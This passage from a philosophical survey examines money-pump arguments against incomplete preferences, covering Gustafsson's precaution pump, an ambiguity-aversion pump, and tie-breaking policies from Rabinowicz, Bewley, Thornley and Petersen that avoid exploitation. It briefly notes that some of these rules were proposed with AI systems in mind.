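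*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* raises a similar problem and considers whether we could accept both verdicts. Taking A− at node 2 would then be fine as a single choice but irrational as the end of a sequence, and the agent would have no overall answer about what to do. Since every choice completes many sequences, some as long as the person's life, there would be many verdicts to reconcile.

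Broome presents Rabinowicz's position in terms of preferences. An agent who acts on a preference each time prefers B to A and then A− to B. Each preference is permissible alone, but with A ≻ A− they form a cycle:

A− ≻ B ≻ A ≻ A−

Broome asks why cycles are impermissible. Answering that they lead to money pumps doesn't explain what went wrong in this one. Rabinowicz's independent answer is that preferring one thing to another means favouring it to a greater degree. Degrees can't form a cycle, so the agent can't have all three preferences at once. But then an agent who acts on their preferences must have changed their mind between the two swaps, and Broome sees nothing irrational in changing one's mind after reconsidering.

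Broome's own solution is to treat the comparison facing Sartre's student as vague. As with indeterminate preferences, one of the student's two choices was then certainly wrong, but there is no fact about which. Broome adds that a choice can be more or less permissible. If the safer route was very nearly good enough to be definitely better than staying, most of the fault lies in the decision to stay. The student may reasonably regret that decision and take the dangerous route to correct it, despite the extra danger.

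This solution explains why the student can't be entirely in the right, while still allowing him to change his mind. But someone who really has a preferential gap can't use it, because it assumes that any precise version of the comparison would rank the options.

### Could there be no mistake at all?

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* concludes that a person who makes both swaps need be no less rational than one who doesn't. It reaches this view by showing that three plausible principles conflict:

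- It is less rational to make a series of choices that you know will leave you with something worse than you could have had than to make a series that won't.
- If one series of choices is more rational than another, some choice within it must be more rational too.
- How rational it is to choose an option depends only on how it compares with the other options available at the time.

Suppose Ann turns down an improved law career (A+) for the clarinet (B), and can then swap the clarinet for ordinary law (A). Bob turns down an improved clarinet career (B+) for law (A), and can then swap law for the ordinary clarinet career (B). By the first principle, it is more rational for Ann to keep the clarinet and for Bob to stay in law. By the second, this difference in rationality must lie in their final choices, since keeping or swapping doesn't change what they chose before. But Ann and Bob have the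 same two final options, A and B. By the third principle, the comparison between A and B would have to favour B for Ann and A for Bob, which is impossible.

The paper rejects the first principle using cases in which two people choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. On the standard view, neither has acted irrationally. The paper then describes two parents with identical preferences choosing for their child. One picks A or B, and the other decides whether to keep that choice or switch to a soured version of the alternative.

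| | Stay | Switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | B− |
| B | B | A− |

Whatever one parent does, the other has no preference between their own two options. So neither has a reason to change their choice, even if the child gets A− when A was possible. If these parents aren't irrational, the paper argues, then one person who makes both choices at different times isn't irrational either.

The prisoner's dilemma supports this argument less than it seems to. A prisoner who cooperates does worse than they would have by defecting, whereas the parent who decides whether to switch can guarantee A or B by staying, without giving up anything they prefer. Since both parents know this and want the same things for their child, it is harder to excuse them for ending up with A− than to excuse the prisoners for both defecting.

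## How does Gustafsson's forcing pump against incomplete preferences work?

The simple pump against gaps leaves the person free to keep the clarinet, so an exploiter can't rely on it. Gustafsson first argues that a rational person with a gap would be cautious and refuse the first swap in this pump. He then constructs a longer series of offers in which the same caution makes them pay for the law career they already have.

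### The precaution principle

Suppose you can take X now or go on to a second choice between Y and X−, a soured version of X. You prefer X to X−, you don't prefer Y to X−, and you know the whole set-up. By the precaution principle, which Gustafsson calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, you should take X. In the simple pump, X is the law career (A), X− is the soured law career (A−) and Y is the clarinet (B), so the person should stay in law.

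He derives the principle from four premises:

- Irrationality of single sourings: someone who knows the set-up, goes on to the second choice and then takes X− has violated some requirement of rationality.
- Rational decomposition: if someone with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Future-choice independence: whether a choice is rational, and whether the beliefs and preferences behind it are, doesn't depend on what the person actually chooses later.
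- Decision-tree separability: what is rational at a node depends only on what the person can still reach from it.

The derivation is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the person swaps law for the clarinet, and neither this choice nor their beliefs and preferences are irrational. If they went on to take A−, whether or not they really would, the two swaps together would be irrational, by the irrationality of single sourings. Their beliefs and preferences would still not be irrational, because by future-choice independence the later swap can't make them so. So by rational decomposition, one of the two swaps would be irrational.

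The irrational swap is the first one, because the swap at node 2 is between A− and the clarinet, and the person prefers neither. By separability, it makes no difference there that they once had law. By future-choice independence, whether giving up law is irrational can't depend on whether the person later takes A− or keeps the clarinet. Giving up law is therefore irrational in both cases, which contradicts the supposition.

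The proof also assumes that if the person had chosen differently at node 2, their earlier beliefs and preferences would have been the same. Gustafsson defends this with a distinction from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. With a different choice, some past facts about undisturbed quantum states might have been different, but every past fact that a measuring device could have detected without significantly disturbing the system would have been the same. A person's beliefs and preferences are facts of this detectable kind.

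He also gives a shorter argument, which he considers slightly less conclusive. An outcome is rationally allowed if the person could reach it by choices that aren't irrational. Giving up law has two such outcomes, the clarinet and A−, so the person risks a loss with no chance of getting anything they prefer. He generalises this into a rule called precautionary backward induction. It is irrational to choose one option over another if a rationally allowed outcome of the first is worse than a rationally allowed outcome of the second, and the reverse isn't true.

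Precaution stops the simple pump but not Hammond's version, in which both first choices carry the same risk. Gustafsson doesn't rely on Hammond's version, though, because the exploiter could end up merely swapping one career for the other.

### Four offers

In the Precaution Money Pump, the person starts with the law career and receives up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series. Suppose each souring is now a small fee paid to the person making the offers, and each fee lowers both scores by 1.

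```
[1]-- decline --[2]-- decline --[3]-- decline --[4]-- decline -- A
 |               |               |               |
accept          accept          accept          accept
 |               |               |               |
 A−              A−−             B               B−
```

| Option | First ranking | Second ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (law) | 10 | 0 |
| A− (law, one fee) | 9 | −1 |
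| A−− (law, two fees) | 8 | −2 |
| B (clarinet) | 0 | 10 |
| B− (clarinet, one fee) | −1 | 9 |

The person prefers law with fewer fees to law with more, and the clarinet without a fee to the clarinet with one. They have a gap between every version of law and every version of the clarinet, because law is always higher in the first ranking and the clarinet is always higher in the second.

At node 4 the person chooses between A and B−. They have no preference, so they might take either.

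At node 3 they can take B or go on to a choice between B− and A. They prefer B to B−, and they don't prefer A to B−. The precaution principle covers this situation, with the clarinet in place of X, so they take B.

At node 2 the agent predicts that they would take B at node 3, so they are in effect choosing between A−− and B. They again have no preference, and might take either one.

At node 1 the agent can take A− or go on to what is in effect a choice between A−− and B. They prefer A− to A−−, and they don't prefer B to A−−. The precaution principle applies again, so they take A−.

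The person has paid a fee for the law career, which they could have kept for free by declining all four offers. The pump is forcing because the person makes only one choice and the precaution principle requires it. The exploiter also never risks having to hand over the clarinet.

The same offers don't work on someone who averages the two rankings. That person gives A and B 5 points each, A− and B− 4 each, and A−− 3. At node 4 they keep law, since 5 points is more than 4. At node 3 they are indifferent between taking the clarinet and going on to keep law. Going on from either of the first two nodes therefore gets them 5 points, so they decline A−− and A− and finish with one career or the other without paying.

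The offers also wouldn't make people who don't look ahead pay for the law career. A myopic person would decline both A− and A−−, because they prefer what they have. A naive person would too, because they would be aiming for A or B. Either could still end up with B− after turning down B.

Gustafsson points out that the exploiter can demand a ruinous payment by adding rounds of offers before the existing one, as long as small differences in money don't close the gaps. One way is to add a round of four offers in which every option is one fee worse: A−−, then law with three fees, then B−, then B−−. The person knows they would pay one fee in the existing round, so reaching it is worth A− to them. By the same reasoning as before, they accept the first offer in the new round and pay two fees. Another round before that one would cost them three, and so on. Both careers become more expensive at the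 same rate, so the gap between them remains.

### Choosing after a mistake

In the Upfront pump of Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, every choice that backward induction prescribes ends the series. The Precaution pump lacks this feature, because declining at node 2 leads to node 3 and isn't irrational by the reasoning above. So one might worry that the argument assumes the person would still trust their own rationality after choosing irrationally.

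Gustafsson shows that it needs only the same weak assumption as the Upfront pump, which covers just the nodes that the person can reach without an irrational choice. The proof eliminates the later nodes one at a time:

1. Suppose the person can reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 without an irrational choice. At node 3 they know that they might take either option at node 4, so by precaution it is irrational to decline B. But then they can't reach node 4 without an irrational choice, which contradicts the supposition.
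2. Suppose they can reach nodes 2 and 3 without an irrational choice. Since they can't reach node 4 in this way, they would accept B at node 3. At node 2 they might therefore choose either A−− or B. At node 1 they know this, so by precaution it is irrational to decline A−. But then they can't reach node 2 without an irrational choice, which is another contradiction.
3. Suppose they can reach node 2 without an irrational choice. Since they can't reach node 3 in this way, they would accept A−− at node 2. At node 1 they are then choosing between A− and A−−, and they prefer A−. Declining is irrational, so they can't reach node 2 without an irrational choice after all.

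It is therefore irrational to decline the first offer.

### A pump against ambiguity aversion

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use the same modest assumption about backward induction to argue that people who dislike bets with unknown odds can be money-pumped even if their preferences are complete. Bewley modelled such people as having incomplete preferences, but many later theories give them complete ones.

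One of their examples uses two urns, a standard case from Daniel Ellsberg. Half the balls in the first urn are red and half black, and the second contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw a ball from each. A person who is averse to ambiguity prefers a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from the first urn is red to one that pays $100 if the ball from the second is red. They also prefer the first urn when the tickets pay on black.

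Suppose the person is going to hear whether the two balls have the same colour, and nothing else. If the colours match, the two red tickets win in exactly the same cases, so the person will have no preference between them. The two black tickets will also be equally good. If the colours differ, there are two possibilities:

- The person no longer prefers the red ticket on the first urn. They then know in advance that they will lose this preference whatever they hear.
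- They still prefer it. But when the colours differ, black from the second urn wins exactly when red from the first does, and black from the first urn wins exactly when red from the second does. They must therefore prefer the black ticket on the second urn to the one on the first. So they know in advance that they will lose their preference for the black ticket on the first urn whatever they hear.

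In both cases the person now prefers a ticket X to a ticket Y, but knows that after the news they will like Y at least as much as X. Elga and Gustafsson give the person X−, the ticket X minus a small fee. Before the news, the person can pay a second fee to keep the ticket and receive no further offer, which leaves them with X−−. If they decline, they hear the news and can then swap X− for Y, which they would do because by then they prefer Y to X−. So at the start they are choosing between X−− and Y, and if the fees are small enough they prefer X−−. They pay the second fee, although they could have kept X− by declining both offers.

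Like the gambler who violated independence, this person pays to avoid information. In 1988 Teddy Seidenfeld showed that ambiguity-averse people with complete preferences are open to exploitation, but his result used a strong form of backward induction. Elga and Gustafsson need only the weaker form, because paying the second fee ends the series. Their other main assumption is that once people learn a possibility is false, they no longer care what a ticket would have paid in that case. Elga and Gustafsson build a separate tree for naive and myopic choosers.

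The Elga–Gustafsson pump doesn't need a precaution principle, because the person has a strict preference at every node. For the same reason, it can't replace the Precaution pump. If the second urn could contain any proportion of red balls, Bewley's decision-maker has no preference between the two red tickets, so the argument can't start. Elga and Gustafsson refer readers to Gustafsson's book and a forthcoming article of his for the case against people with incomplete preferences. To infer that ambiguity aversion is irrational, they say, one would also have to show that suitable alternative preferences are safe from money pumps and answer the many objections to treating exploitability as irrationality.

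### The other premises

Gustafsson lists ten premises for the argument against gaps, compared with six for the argument against cycles. Besides the four behind the precaution principle and the weak form of backward induction, he assumes that knowingly paying for something you could have kept for free is irrational, and that the series of four offers is possible. None of the ten is another axiom of expected utility theory. This avoids circularity, because his defence of transitivity assumes completeness.

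He also needs to derive the pump's full pattern of preferences, which includes sourings of both A and B, from the single gap between them. By his definition of a gap, at least one of the options has a souring that preserves the gap. He then assumes symmetry of souring sensitivity, which means that if a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other. He argues that a gap reflects some perplexity about how two options compare, and that if this perplexity survives a small change to one option, it should also survive a small change to the other.

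Symmetry can fail at the edge of a gap. Suppose your evidence supports any chance from 30% to 60% that a new business will succeed, and you follow Bewley's rule. A bet pays £70 if the business succeeds and costs £30 if it fails. On average, the bet breaks even if the chance is 30% and gains £30 if it is 60%. You don't prefer taking the bet to declining it, because taking it is no better at 30%. If the bet gets £1 worse, you still have no preference. But if declining it costs you £1, you prefer the bet, because it is better at every chance in the range.

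This doesn't save you from the pump. You also have a gap between the same bet and £10 for certain, and that gap remains if either side changes by £1, so an exploiter could use that pair instead. You would escape this way only if each of your gaps would close after a small change to one of its options.

Another objection to symmetry is that some options can't be soured. Someone might have a preferential gap between existing and never having existed, and it is hard to see what would make never existing slightly worse. Gustafsson answers that expected utility theory and the symmetry premise can be restricted to outcomes that a person could face in some decision.

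The premise of preferential invulnerability extends the argument to everyone with a preferential gap. Under this premise, if a set of preferences would force you to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, having those preferences is irrational in every situation. Gustafsson argues that rationality can't depend on luck, by analogy with the debate over whether morality can. On his view, two people with the same gaps are equally rational, even if only one of them ever meets an exploiter.

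The claim that single sourings are irrational needs more support than it may seem to. In the simple pump, someone who ends up with A− has paid for the career they started with. At nodes 3 and 4 of the Precaution pump, someone who declines B and then accepts B− has only missed a better deal. They exchanged law for something they don't like any less, and they never had the clarinet without a fee. Yet Gustafsson needs these choices to be irrational too, since otherwise precaution wouldn't require the person to take B at node 3.

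Gustafsson's treatment of infinite offers implies that missing a better deal isn't always irrational. The premise is consistent with this, since it covers only a pair of choices in which the better option was available. But an aversion to being exploited can't support the premise.

The case of Sartre's student supports it better. He turns down the safe route and then takes the dangerous one, and these two choices have the same structure as those at nodes 3 and 4. Most people would agree that something has gone wrong, although nobody has exploited him. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* denies that he must have been irrational.

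### Is there anything to fear at node 4?

The person at node 3 might reasonably ask why they need to be careful. If they decline B, they will face a choice between law and the clarinet with a fee (B−), and they can avoid B− by keeping law.

Gustafsson answers that by then they will have no reason to avoid B−. They don't prefer law to B−, and by separability it doesn't matter that they could have had B. He makes the same point about the simple pump on the Effective Altruism Forum, in reply to someone who had proposed a policy for avoiding it. He says that an agent at the second node has no reason to rule out A−, even if it remembers turning down A.

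This shows that the person at node 3 can't rule out taking B−, but not that this possibility should matter more to them than the possibility of taking A. Suppose they expect to keep law at node 4 with probability p and take B− otherwise. If each ranking scores a lottery by its average, going on from node 3 scores 11p − 1 on the first ranking and 9 − 9p on the second, while taking B scores 0 and 10. Taking B always scores higher on the second ranking, but going on scores higher on the first whenever p is greater than 1/11. So the person has no preference between taking B and going on, unless they think the chance that they would keep law is at most one in eleven.

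The same is true at node 1. Going on leads to A−− with some probability q, and to B otherwise. Going on therefore scores 8q on the first ranking and 10 − 12q on the second. A− scores 9 and −1, so the person prefers to pay the fee only if q is at least 11/12. Someone who might choose either option at the later nodes therefore does not prefer the options that precaution requires.

The argument that declining B offers no gain also looks weaker in these terms. Someone who declines B and keeps law gains ten points on the first ranking and loses ten on the second. Someone who declines B and takes B− loses one point on each. Gustafsson counts the first result as no gain because the person doesn't prefer law to the clarinet. That would be right if they were indifferent, but someone who can't weigh the two rankings against each other stands to gain on one of them, and it isn't clear why a small sure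 loss on both should override that gain.

Gustafsson can reply that the calculation treats the person's own later choice as a matter of chance, and that it relies on independence, which he defends only after defending completeness. More importantly, his main derivation of the precaution principle doesn't weigh risks. Anyone who rejects the principle has to reject one of the derivation's four premises. They could deny that the student's two choices are irrational together, or agree with Rabinowicz that a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is.

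Rejecting the precaution principle would also affect Gustafsson's treatment of infinite offers. There he uses a cautious rule to show that accepting every offer isn't permissible, and this rule gives the same results as the precaution principle at nodes 1 and 3. Someone who thinks the person can safely decline would therefore need to restrict the rule or answer the infinite case in another way.

### Being certain of a later choice

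The pump is even less of a threat to a person who knows what they would do at node 4. People often use a fixed habit to choose between options they can't rank, and someone with such a habit could predict their own choice. Suppose one person always picks law when they have no preference, and another always picks the clarinet. If each is certain of their habit and uses ordinary backward induction, neither pays.

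| Node | Always picks law | Always picks the clarinet | Follows precaution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | keeps A | takes B− | might do either |
| 3 | declines, expecting A | takes B, because declining leads to B− | takes B |
| 2 | declines, expecting A | declines, expecting B | might do either |
| 1 | declines, expecting A | declines, expecting B | takes A− |
| Result | A | B | A− |

An agent who tosses a coin at every node where they have no preference does worse than either. If their rankings average lotteries as before, they have no preference at any of the four nodes. They accept A− half the time and A−− a quarter of the time, so they pay for law three times in four. But they aren't required to toss coins, so their losses don't make the pump forcing.

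Gustafsson holds that people who are certain of their tie-breaking rule must still take precautions, like the lawyer who is sure to refuse A− in the simple pump. He thinks his premises are no less plausible when the person is certain.

In that case, it does seem less plausible that single sourings are irrational. Suppose Sartre's student has excellent evidence that he will never leave his mother, and turns down the safe route because he is sure he won't want any route. The next day, to his surprise, he leaves by the dangerous one. He was wrong about himself, but it isn't usually irrational to act on a well-supported belief that turns out to be false. Gustafsson might reply that both choices were the student's own, so the student can't excuse the first by saying he didn't expect to make the second. But if he has that much control over his choices, it is harder to see why he had to protect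 himself against the second in advance.

Gustafsson also lets the person rely on some predictions about their own choices but not others. The argument for paying at node 1 depends on their prediction that they would take B at node 3, which they can rely on because they believe that rationality requires it. They can't rely on a prediction that they would keep law at node 4, even if it is just as certain, because taking B− wouldn't be irrational. So an outcome that the person is sure they would avoid still counts against going on if choosing it would be rational. This is probably the weakest point in the argument, since what matters to someone deciding whether to go on is where they will end up.

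Gustafsson suspects that the certainty objection gets its appeal from a different objection. People who are certain that they would follow their tie-breaking rule may also feel that it would be irrational to break it. If they are right, taking B− at node 4 would be a mistake for someone whose rule favours law, and the pump would fail. But B− would then be irrational for this person and not for someone else with the same preferences and the same two options, only because of the rule this person had settled on earlier. That contradicts separability.

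## Can an agent avoid the pump by remembering what it turned down?

The Precaution pump works only if someone who has declined the clarinet (B) might rationally accept the clarinet with a fee (B−) at the next node. Several writers have proposed rules that would prevent this by letting people consider an earlier plan, a current possession or a refused offer, but only to settle choices that their preferences leave open. Someone who follows such a rule therefore never has to act against their preferences, as the resolute gambler does by turning down $1 million that they want.

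### Keeping to a plan when nothing favours leaving it

Under what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, someone who has adopted a plan keeps to it unless they prefer to leave it. He traces the rule to Rabinowicz's *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), which defends people who violate independence. Such people can protect themselves with backward induction, but it doesn't predict what they will do at a later node where two moves are equally good.

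Rabinowicz's *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet* (1995), a Swedish article based on the same work, explains how to fill this gap. The person splits the problem into several versions, one for each tied move, and assumes in each that they will make that move. They then work backwards through each version as usual. A plan is feasible if they would carry it out once they had begun, and they choose the best of the feasible plans. Rabinowicz's reason for splitting the problem is that people can expect to follow a plan as long as they have no reason to depart from it.

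Suppose the person in the Precaution pump plans to decline all four offers and keep law (A). At node 4 they don't prefer B− to law, at node 3 they don't prefer the clarinet to law, and at node 2 they prefer law to A−−. They wouldn't prefer to leave the plan at any of these nodes, so it is feasible. The plan to decline B and then take B− isn't feasible, because at node 3 they would prefer to take B. Since they can count on getting law for free, they have no reason to pay for it at node 1.

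This version of the rule is a prediction, and Gustafsson notes that Rabinowicz may not have meant that leaving a plan would be irrational. In Rabinowicz's broader proposal, which he calls wise choice, people consider only the plans that they expect to carry out after adopting them, so those with more self-control have more plans to choose from. Rabinowicz thinks that self-control is desirable, varies between people and can be trained. But he denies that rationality requires it, because whether a decision is rational depends on the person's beliefs and values when they make it.

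### Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz on ties

Rabinowicz needed an account of ties to answer Teddy Seidenfeld. In 1988 Seidenfeld argued that a sophisticated chooser who violates independence must also violate dynamic substitution, the principle that replacing a move in a plan with an equally good one doesn't affect whether the plan is acceptable. He also offered a proof that anyone who ranks plans consistently, uses backward induction and has stable preferences must accept this principle.

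Rabinowicz looks for a counterexample in Allais's lotteries. Suppose someone is indifferent between a 10/11 chance of $5 million and $650,000 for certain. They have an 11% chance of getting to choose between the two, and otherwise they get nothing. Planning to take the gamble gives them a 10% chance of $5 million, and planning to take the cash gives them an 11% chance of $650,000. Like many people who face Allais's lotteries, they prefer the 10% chance of the bigger prize. They therefore prefer one plan to the other, even though the plans differ only in which of two options they would choose, and they are indifferent between those options.

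This assumes that they would follow either plan through the tie. Rabinowicz considers two other assumptions:

- The person expects to choose at random. They can't then count on carrying out either plan, so neither is feasible.
- A plan counts as feasible if the person might carry it out. Both plans then give a 5% chance of $5 million and a 5.5% chance of $650,000, so both are acceptable, as Seidenfeld's proof requires. But how good a plan is now depends on what else is available. If someone removed the gamble, the plan to take the cash would get worse, because the person would have lost the chance of departing from it. The proof also assumes that the ranking of plans doesn't change in this way.

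In a further exchange in *Theory and Decision* in 2000, Seidenfeld replied that his proof covers only agents whose preferences are stable, and that someone with these preferences can't remain indifferent at the later node. Rabinowicz answered in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000) by clarifying what stability means.

One way to judge the dispute is to add a dollar to the cash. Someone who was indifferent between the cash and the gamble, and who follows the Conservative Approach, now prefers the cash and takes it, so their earlier choice to stick with the gamble doesn't look like a preference. The test is less helpful when the person has a preferential gap between the options. A clarinettist with such a gap who follows the approach will turn down even a slightly improved law career, and an observer would find it hard to tell this from preferring the clarinet.

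### Keeping what you have

Under Bewley's inertia rule, people give up what they have only for something they prefer. Following it requires no plan and no memory of refused offers. In the Precaution pump, someone who has the law career and follows this rule declines all four offers because they don't prefer any of them to law.

Economists had noticed that people often behave like this. Behavioural economists usually explain it by supposing that preferences change with what a person owns, according to Mandler's *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004). Mandler objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several people, which makes it impossible to judge whether their decisions leave them better or worse off. He argues that unchanging but incomplete preferences can explain the same behaviour. The resulting choices can look cyclic, as in the example of the clarinettist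 and the lawyer, and Mandler defends this kind of intransitivity as rational in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). The philosopher Toby Handfield applies the idea to value in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*. He suggests that people may reasonably keep to the status quo when options are incommensurate, and uses this to answer philosophers who deny that "better than" is transitive.

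The inertia rule gives no help when a choice has no status quo, such as when someone who has neither career must choose one.

Inertia can also make people miss a gain. Suppose a lawyer can swap law for the clarinet, and then the clarinet for an improved law career (A+).

| Option | First ranking | Second ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (law) | 10 | 0 |
| B (clarinet) | 0 | 10 |
| A+ (improved law) | 11 | 1 |

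The lawyer would like to end with A+ (improved law). But after the first swap they would have the clarinet, which they would keep because they don't prefer A+ to it. Foreseeing this, they don't prefer to make the first swap, so they stay in law even though A+ was available. The Conservative Approach does better here, because a person who plans to make both swaps has no reason to stop halfway and so gets A+.

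### Never taking anything worse than what you refused

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy based on the options an agent has refused, rather than on its plans or possessions. The agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. In the simple pump, someone who follows this policy and gave up law for the clarinet won't take the worse law career (A−).

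The policy has the following effects in the Precaution pump.

| Node | Options | Already refused | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A or B− | A−, A−−, B | keeps A, because they prefer B to B− |
| 3 | B, or go on and get A | A−, A−− | might do either |
| 2 | A−−, or go on and get A or B | A− | goes on, because they prefer A− to A−− |
| 1 | A−, or go on and get A or B | nothing | goes on |

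The person hasn't refused anything yet at node 1, so the policy doesn't settle the choice there. But they can see that going on will give them law or the clarinet. They prefer law to A−, and they don't prefer A− to the clarinet. Under Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction, they paid because going on might have led to A−−. If the policy rules out A−−, the same reasoning favours declining to pay. They then either keep law by declining every offer or take the clarinet at node 3, and pay nothing either way.

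The policy also works in Hammond's version of the simple pump, where precaution couldn't help. Someone who has turned down the clarinet for law won't then swap law for the soured clarinet career, and the same holds with the careers reversed.

### Does the policy ever conflict with preference?

Thornley proves that following the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which offers it will get, and that it can use backward induction.

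Suppose the agent can take A or go on to a choice between B and C. If it likes both B and C less than A, it can foresee this and take A. So if it goes on, there is at least one of them that it doesn't like less than A. For the policy to make the agent choose against its preferences at the second node, it would have to exclude one option, say B, because A ≻ B, while the agent preferred B to C. But then A ≻ C by transitivity, so the agent would like both options less than A and would have taken A at the first node.

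The argument extends to longer series of choices. An option is permitted if the agent has not refused anything it prefers to that option. By transitivity, anything the agent prefers to a permitted option is also permitted. So if finitely many options are left and at least one is permitted, the agent can choose a permitted option and prefer none of the others to it. The agent needs foresight only to make sure that at least one permitted option is left. An agent that heads from the start for an outcome to which it prefers nothing else in the tree will always have one.

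After a mistake, the policy may leave the agent with no permitted option. Suppose Broome's student wrongly stays on the first day, when both routes are clearly better than staying. He prefers the safe route he refused to both of his remaining options, so the policy excludes both, including the dangerous route that he should now take.

Bad luck causes the same difficulty. Suppose an agent turns down £50 for a coin toss that pays £200 on heads and offers a choice between £10 and £5 on tails. The toss is a reasonable gamble, but if it lands tails, both options are worse than the £50 the agent refused. The policy therefore needs another clause, and the obvious one is that the agent should follow its preferences when every option is worse than something it refused.

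### Petersen's rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, deals with chance by comparing whole plans instead of final outcomes. A plan specifies what to do in every eventuality, so the person who loses the coin toss can take the £10 without violating the plan they chose. The rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two steps:

1. Find the plans that are acceptable given the agent's present preferences. To do this, discard every plan to which the agent prefers another available plan. Then discard any remaining plan that the agent regards as exactly as good as a discarded one, and so on.
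2. Among the acceptable plans, don't choose one that was worse than another plan when both were available.

In the simple pump, A− and the clarinet are both acceptable at node 2. A− is worse than law, which was available at node 1, so the person keeps the clarinet. The second step only breaks ties, so it can't make anyone choose against their preferences. It also seems to give the right result for Broome's student, who has only one acceptable option on the second day and so has no tie to break.

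Petersen assumes a condition from the economist Kotaro Suzumura that is weaker than transitivity. It requires that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, such as A ≿ B ≿ C ≻ A. Any preferences that meet this condition can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking.

Petersen separates two kinds of protection. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Agents that meet Suzumura's condition are unexploitable even if they consider each offer by itself, at least when no chance is involved. This doesn't contradict Gustafsson, because in the Precaution pump it is preferences together with precaution that compel the payment. Opportunism is harder to achieve, and Petersen proves several results about it:

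- Naive choosers who use the rule are opportunistic when there is no chance involved. A plan that they find acceptable now will stay acceptable as they carry it out. This also holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it.
- For sophisticated choosers, Rabinowicz's method of splitting ties isn't enough if they apply only the first step. Backward induction compares the options at one node at a time, and an option that is acceptable there may be unacceptable in a wider comparison.
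- Sophisticated choosers who use both steps are opportunistic, even if the probability of an event does depend on their later plans, as it would if somebody had predicted them.

No proof is needed for resolute choosers, since they pick an acceptable plan at the start and carry it out. The results show that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every loss of this kind without adopting new preferences. They don't show that breaking the rule would be irrational, which is Gustafsson's objection.

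### Refused options as sunk costs

Gustafsson extends his sunk-cost objection from the simple pump to the Conservative Approach by considering how the person could reason at node 4. Suppose they had planned to decline every offer and keep law. They didn't prefer this plan to the one that ends with B− when they adopted it. Presumably they passed over the B− plan only because they preferred one that ends with B. At node 4 they can no longer get B, so they have lost their only reason for avoiding B−. Taking B− would make their earlier refusal of B look irrational, but Gustafsson thinks this doesn't affect whether taking it is rational now.

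As with the simple pump, one can reply that the agent is only using the past to settle a choice that its preferences leave open. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) goes further and applies a rational analysis of incomplete preferences to the sunk-cost effect itself and to the tendency to stick with the status quo. If this analysis is right, some behaviour that psychologists treat as error may be a sensible way to choose between options that one's preferences don't rank.

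But permission to break ties this way doesn't refute Gustafsson's argument. If rationality only allows the person to refuse B− at node 4, it also allows them to take it. His derivation of the precaution principle then still applies, so declining B is irrational even if they are sure they will refuse B−. To block the derivation, rationality must require them to refuse B−. Gustafsson grants that the Conservative Approach would defeat the Precaution pump if it were a requirement, but such a requirement would violate separability.

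Defenders of a permission could instead reject one of the derivation's other premises, and Rabinowicz's view of self-control gives them a reason to. If one person reliably avoids anything worse than what they have refused, and another often doesn't, it seems that only the second needs to be cautious at node 3. Gustafsson's principle requires the same caution of both, so it looks like good advice for people who can't predict themselves rather than a requirement on everyone with a gap.

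The objection also has less force if the question is how an agent will behave. Thornley and Petersen were writing about AI systems, and a system that follows one of these rules avoids the loss whether or not rationality requires the rule.

### Does the agent end up acting as if its preferences were complete?

Suppose someone turns down an improved law career (A+) for the clarinet. Under Thornley's policy, they will then refuse ordinary law whenever it is offered, even though they have a gap between ordinary law and the clarinet. An observer who saw only these later refusals would conclude that the person prefers the clarinet to ordinary law. Each new refusal excludes more options, so one might expect the gaps to disappear in practice.

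An agent that follows this policy can still have preference gaps among the options open to it, because the policy excludes only options that are worse than something the agent has refused. Suppose a person has refused both law, which scores 10 and 0 on the two rankings, and the clarinet, which scores 0 and 10. They will no longer accept worse versions of either, but they may still accept careers that score 9 and 1, 5 and 5, or 1 and 9, and they have a preference gap between any two of these.

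A stricter rule, requiring all the person's choices to be best on the same ranking, would bring them closer to complete preferences. After giving up law for the clarinet, they would have to follow the second ranking from then on. Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule are looser. They let someone choose a career that scores 4 on both rankings over law and the clarinet, because neither law nor the clarinet is better on both rankings, even though the chosen career isn't top on either ranking.

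Petersen calls the gradual loss of gaps "trammelling" and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows the structure of its decision tree, including what might happen by chance. The argument is conceptual and uses the philosopher Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require and those the agent actually makes. Petersen imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred that option. It chose arbitrarily between two plans and is now carrying one out.

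A critic of Petersen's article replied that the agent still loses its preference gaps, only earlier, because it picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that the agent's preferences haven't changed. An agent that picks B from A, A+ and B might pick A+ if it faced the same choice again, so picking B doesn't show that it prefers B.

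Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on the question. When no chance is involved, an agent following Petersen's rule always reaches an outcome that some complete ranking would put at the top, so one run from start to finish can't reveal a gap in its preferences, but several runs, each started afresh, can. The agent might choose law over the clarinet on one occasion, the clarinet over law on another, and the soured law career over the clarinet on a third, but it would never choose the soured law career when ordinary law was available. The gap still violates the completeness axiom, which concerns what an agent prefers, but it may no longer affect what the agent does in the middle of a plan.

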